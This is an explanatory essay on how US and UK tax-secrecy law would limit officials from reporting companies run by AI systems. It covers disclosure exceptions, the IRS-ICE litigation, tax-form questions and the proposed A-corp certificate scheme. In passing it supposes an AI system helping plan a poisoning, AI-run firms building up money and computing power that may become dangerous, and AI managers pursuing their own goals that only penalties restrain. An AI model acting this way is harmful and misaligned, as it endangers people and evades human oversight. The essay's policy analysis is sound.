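Section 6103 of the US tax code makes returns and "return information" confidential unless the code allows their disclosure. Return information, as defined in govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, includes any data that the IRS receives, records or collects while working out whether someone owes tax. An examiner's note that an AI system approves a shop's spending would therefore be confidential, as would the fact that the IRS had audited the shop. Former employees must also keep this information confidential. Wilful disclosure is a felony with a maximum sentence of five years.

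The secrecy rule doesn't cover data that nobody can link to a particular taxpayer. The IRS could therefore warn the public about a trend, for example by announcing that its examiners had come across 40 AI-run firms in a year, as long as it didn't identify them. Examiners could also share information about the firms with Treasury colleagues who needed it for tax purposes, which include developing tax policy. However, examiners currently have no code for recording such firms.

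For crimes, the exceptions depend on where the IRS got its information. Congress did not want investigators to get a taxpayer's information more easily from the IRS than from the taxpayer, according to *Disclosure to Federal Agencies for Administration of Non-Tax Criminal Laws* (2025), a chapter of the IRS's staff manual. So the strongest protection covers whatever the taxpayer supplied, including the firm's books and an officer's answers in an interview, and whatever a bookkeeper or accountant supplied on the taxpayer's behalf.

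Information from a bank or an independent witness has less protection than information from the taxpayer. If a company officer and a bank give an examiner the same fact, the IRS can use the looser rules only for the bank's version. If staff can't tell where a fact came from, they must treat it as if it came from the taxpayer.

The IRS may volunteer the less protected kind of information to another federal agency if it could be evidence of a federal crime, but not the taxpayer's own information, even when it amounts to a confession. In the manual's example, a return lists $400,000 of drug proceeds as "other income", and the IRS still cannot report it on its own initiative.

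AI control alone would not meet this test, because it is not a crime. But suppose a company's only officer got a bank loan by claiming to manage the company personally, knowing that an AI system managed it. Lying to a federally insured bank to get a loan is a federal crime. If the examiner found the claim in the bank's file and a former employee said it was false, the IRS could report this to the Justice Department in writing. The IRS could not do so if the only evidence was the officer's own admission to the examiner.

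The table covers the main ways in which information about a firm could leave the IRS.

| Who receives it | What the law requires | Is AI control enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A federal agency, on the IRS's initiative | Possible evidence of a federal crime, from someone other than the taxpayer | No |
| A federal agency that asks in writing | A criminal investigation or case, and the taxpayer's name and address; excludes what the taxpayer supplied | No |
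| Federal investigators with a court order | Reasonable cause to believe that someone has committed a specific crime | No |
| Federal or state law enforcement, in an emergency | Imminent danger of death or physical injury | No |
| Federal agencies that deal with terrorism | A possible link to a terrorist threat or activity | No |
| A state tax office | A written request, for state tax purposes | Only if it matters to state tax |
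| The tax committees of Congress | A written request from the chair | Yes, if the chair asks |

Criminal investigators mainly use court orders to get information that a taxpayer gave the IRS, but they must already suspect a crime and have no other reasonable way to get the information. An agency that sends the IRS a written request instead must already know the taxpayer's name and address, so it could not use such a request to get a list of companies run by AI.

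The emergency exception is broader because it covers everything the IRS knows about the taxpayer, whatever the source. If an examiner found messages in which an AI system was helping to plan a poisoning for that week, the IRS could phone federal or state law enforcement, just as it could if a person had written them. But the exception would not cover an AI-run firm that was lawfully building up money and computing power, even if the examiner thought it would become dangerous in a few years.

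The exceptions for crime also cover only federal crimes. *How to Count AIs* notes that Delaware, for example, requires company directors to be human. An examiner who found that a Delaware board had left everything to an AI system could not use these exceptions to tell the state's company registry. Delaware's tax office could ask for information it needed to collect state tax, but the code does not allow the state's governor to see it.

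### The dispute over immigration data

A dispute over immigration enforcement has tested these limits. In 2025 the IRS agreed to share information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for criminal immigration cases. ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS disclosed 47,289, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026).

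The federal appeals court in Washington has ruled on the arrangement twice. In February 2026 it held that the written agreement was probably lawful. The exception for written requests does not cover information that a taxpayer supplied, but it expressly allows the IRS to disclose a taxpayer's name and address.

In September the same court upheld an order against the way the IRS had carried out the agreement. The IRS was supposed to check that ICE had supplied an address for each person. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the IRS instead accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real postcode, and that some of the entries read "Unknown Address".

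The law also allows disclosure only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation or case. The government told the trial judge that a single ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 records. The administration argued that the order against the IRS hindered law enforcement. Judge Cornelia Pillard replied that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court". FedScoop reported that the court also warned that officials who wilfully break the secrecy law face "steep civil and criminal consequences".

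In a separate case, a Massachusetts judge barred ICE and its parent department from using the data they had already received. The government appealed. At a hearing in October 2026, the appeal judges suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose almost anyone's tax records, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. The appeal still appeared undecided in early December.

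The dispute shows that tax secrecy can fail, at least for a while. The IRS handed over the addresses in the summer of 2025, and the first court order against it came in November. A government determined to find AI-run firms might also exceed the legal limits on sharing tax data. But ICE could point to criminal laws that it was enforcing, and no law makes it a crime to let AI run a firm. The IRS also had an address on file for each person it matched, while it has no record of which firms are run by AI.

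### HMRC's duty of confidentiality

British tax officials have a similar duty under the Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005. They may disclose information to carry out HMRC's functions, with the taxpayer's consent, under a court order, or where another law allows it through a "gateway". An official who wrongly reveals information about an identifiable taxpayer can go to prison for up to two years.

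The courts read the exception for HMRC's own functions narrowly. In 2012 a senior HMRC official, Dave Hartnett, briefed two journalists off the record about Patrick McKenna, a promoter of film investment schemes. HMRC argued that good relations with the press helped it collect tax. The Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that the briefing had breached McKenna's confidentiality. An official who told a reporter about an AI-run company would probably have no better defence.

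HMRC has more freedom than the IRS to report crimes. A 2001 anti-terrorism law lets it disclose information to start or assist any criminal investigation, if the disclosure is proportionate. The law doesn't give extra protection to information the taxpayer supplied, so HMRC could pass on a director's admission. HMRC's commissioners can also authorise some disclosures for public safety, with no express requirement that the danger be imminent.

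An AI-run company is also somewhat more likely to involve a crime in Britain, because the law there requires more information about the people behind a company. Giving the company register false information about a director or controlling owner can be an offence. But if a real director registered truthfully and then signed whatever an AI system proposed, HMRC would have no false registration to report as a crime. The director might be neglecting the duty to exercise independent judgement, and courts can disqualify unfit directors. Those are civil matters, so HMRC would need a legal power to report them other than the one it uses for crimes.

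### Who would receive a report

Even if an official could lawfully report an AI-run firm, no US or British agency appears to be responsible for tracking such firms. The US Federal Trade Commission could act if a firm deceived its customers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a listed company misled investors about who ran it. The governments' specialist AI bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US and the AI Security Institute in Britain, mainly test and study AI models and don't inspect the businesses that use them.

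Delaware's plan for AI-managed companies could give a state government this task, but only for the companies that joined. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a separate bill that would make large employers report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Those reports would not go through the tax system, and a firm that had used AI from the start would have no such layoffs to report.

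### How a tax return gains a new question

The IRS could in principle ask firms directly whether AI runs them, but adding the question might take years, as it did for digital assets such as cryptocurrency. In 2014 the IRS announced that it would treat virtual currency as property, so selling it could produce a taxable gain. The IRS first asked about virtual currency on a schedule to the personal return for the 2019 tax year, and moved the question to the front page a year later. Corporations and partnerships first had to answer it for the 2023 tax year, nearly ten years after the announcement.

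The IRS added the digital asset question under its general power to design tax forms, without a specific instruction from Congress. New questions usually need approval from the White House budget office, which considers whether the information will be useful to the agency. The digital asset question passed easily, since people owed tax that they weren't reporting. The IRS had told a court that only about 800 to 900 people a year reported bitcoin transactions from 2013 to 2015. A question about AI management would be harder to justify while no tax depends on the answer.

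Form 990, the return for charities and other tax-exempt organisations, sets a more useful precedent. Since a redesign in 2008, larger organisations have had to state on it whether they delegated control over management duties to "a management company or other person". The form also covers policies that tax law doesn't require, and most of the answers are public. The IRS could add the question about delegating management to business returns and extend it to AI systems, although businesses' answers would be confidential.

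Little is publicly known about how honestly businesses answer the digital asset question. The IRS can check some answers because brokers have had to report customers' digital asset sales since 2025, but it would have no such reports about who makes a firm's decisions. A false answer about who makes them would still help prosecutors, since the officer would have signed the return under penalties of perjury.

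Company officers could honestly disagree about whether AI runs their firm. If an AI system set a shop's prices and its owner could overrule them, one owner might tick "yes" on a tax form and another "no". New York State met a similar problem in 2025, when it began asking employers whether automation had contributed to their mass layoffs. According to early reports, no employer had said yes. Some may have been hiding the truth, but it is often hard to say what caused a layoff. A useful tax question would have to name particular decisions, such as whether an AI system can hire staff or spend more than a certain amount without a person's approval.

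### Tying AI actions to people

*How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, proposes giving officials more to check than a yes-or-no answer about whether AI runs a firm. It starts from the problem that one AI agent can split into many copies, work with agents from other companies and then disappear. If something goes wrong, investigators may not know which agent did it or who was responsible for that agent.

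Under the A-corp proposal, a company's human owners would give a digital certificate to its AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. One agent might be allowed to order stock, for example, but not to borrow money. A contract or payment would legally count as the A-corp's only if it carried the certificate, so officials could trace it to the company and its human owners.

The A-corp proposal is also meant to influence the AI systems themselves. An A-corp would own the money and computing power that its AI managers need to pursue their goals, so fines would give those managers a reason to obey the law. Tax penalties could work the same way. An AI manager that cared only about its own goals might report income honestly to avoid losing money to a penalty. But that depends on a real chance of getting caught, and the IRS audits very few small companies.

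The certificates would give a tax examiner information that current records lack. An A-corp's records would show that an AI system had made a payment and which human owned the company, but not whether that owner understood or supervised what the system did.

The scheme would also miss any firm that kept an ordinary legal form and had a person sign for the AI system. The paper argues that voluntary adoption will not be enough and that the law will have to require A-corps. Officials would still have to find the firms that ignored the requirement, though a violation could give them a legal reason to act. If Congress made violations a federal crime, the IRS could report evidence from banks and other third parties, but current secrecy rules would still stop it from volunteering what the firm itself had said in an audit.
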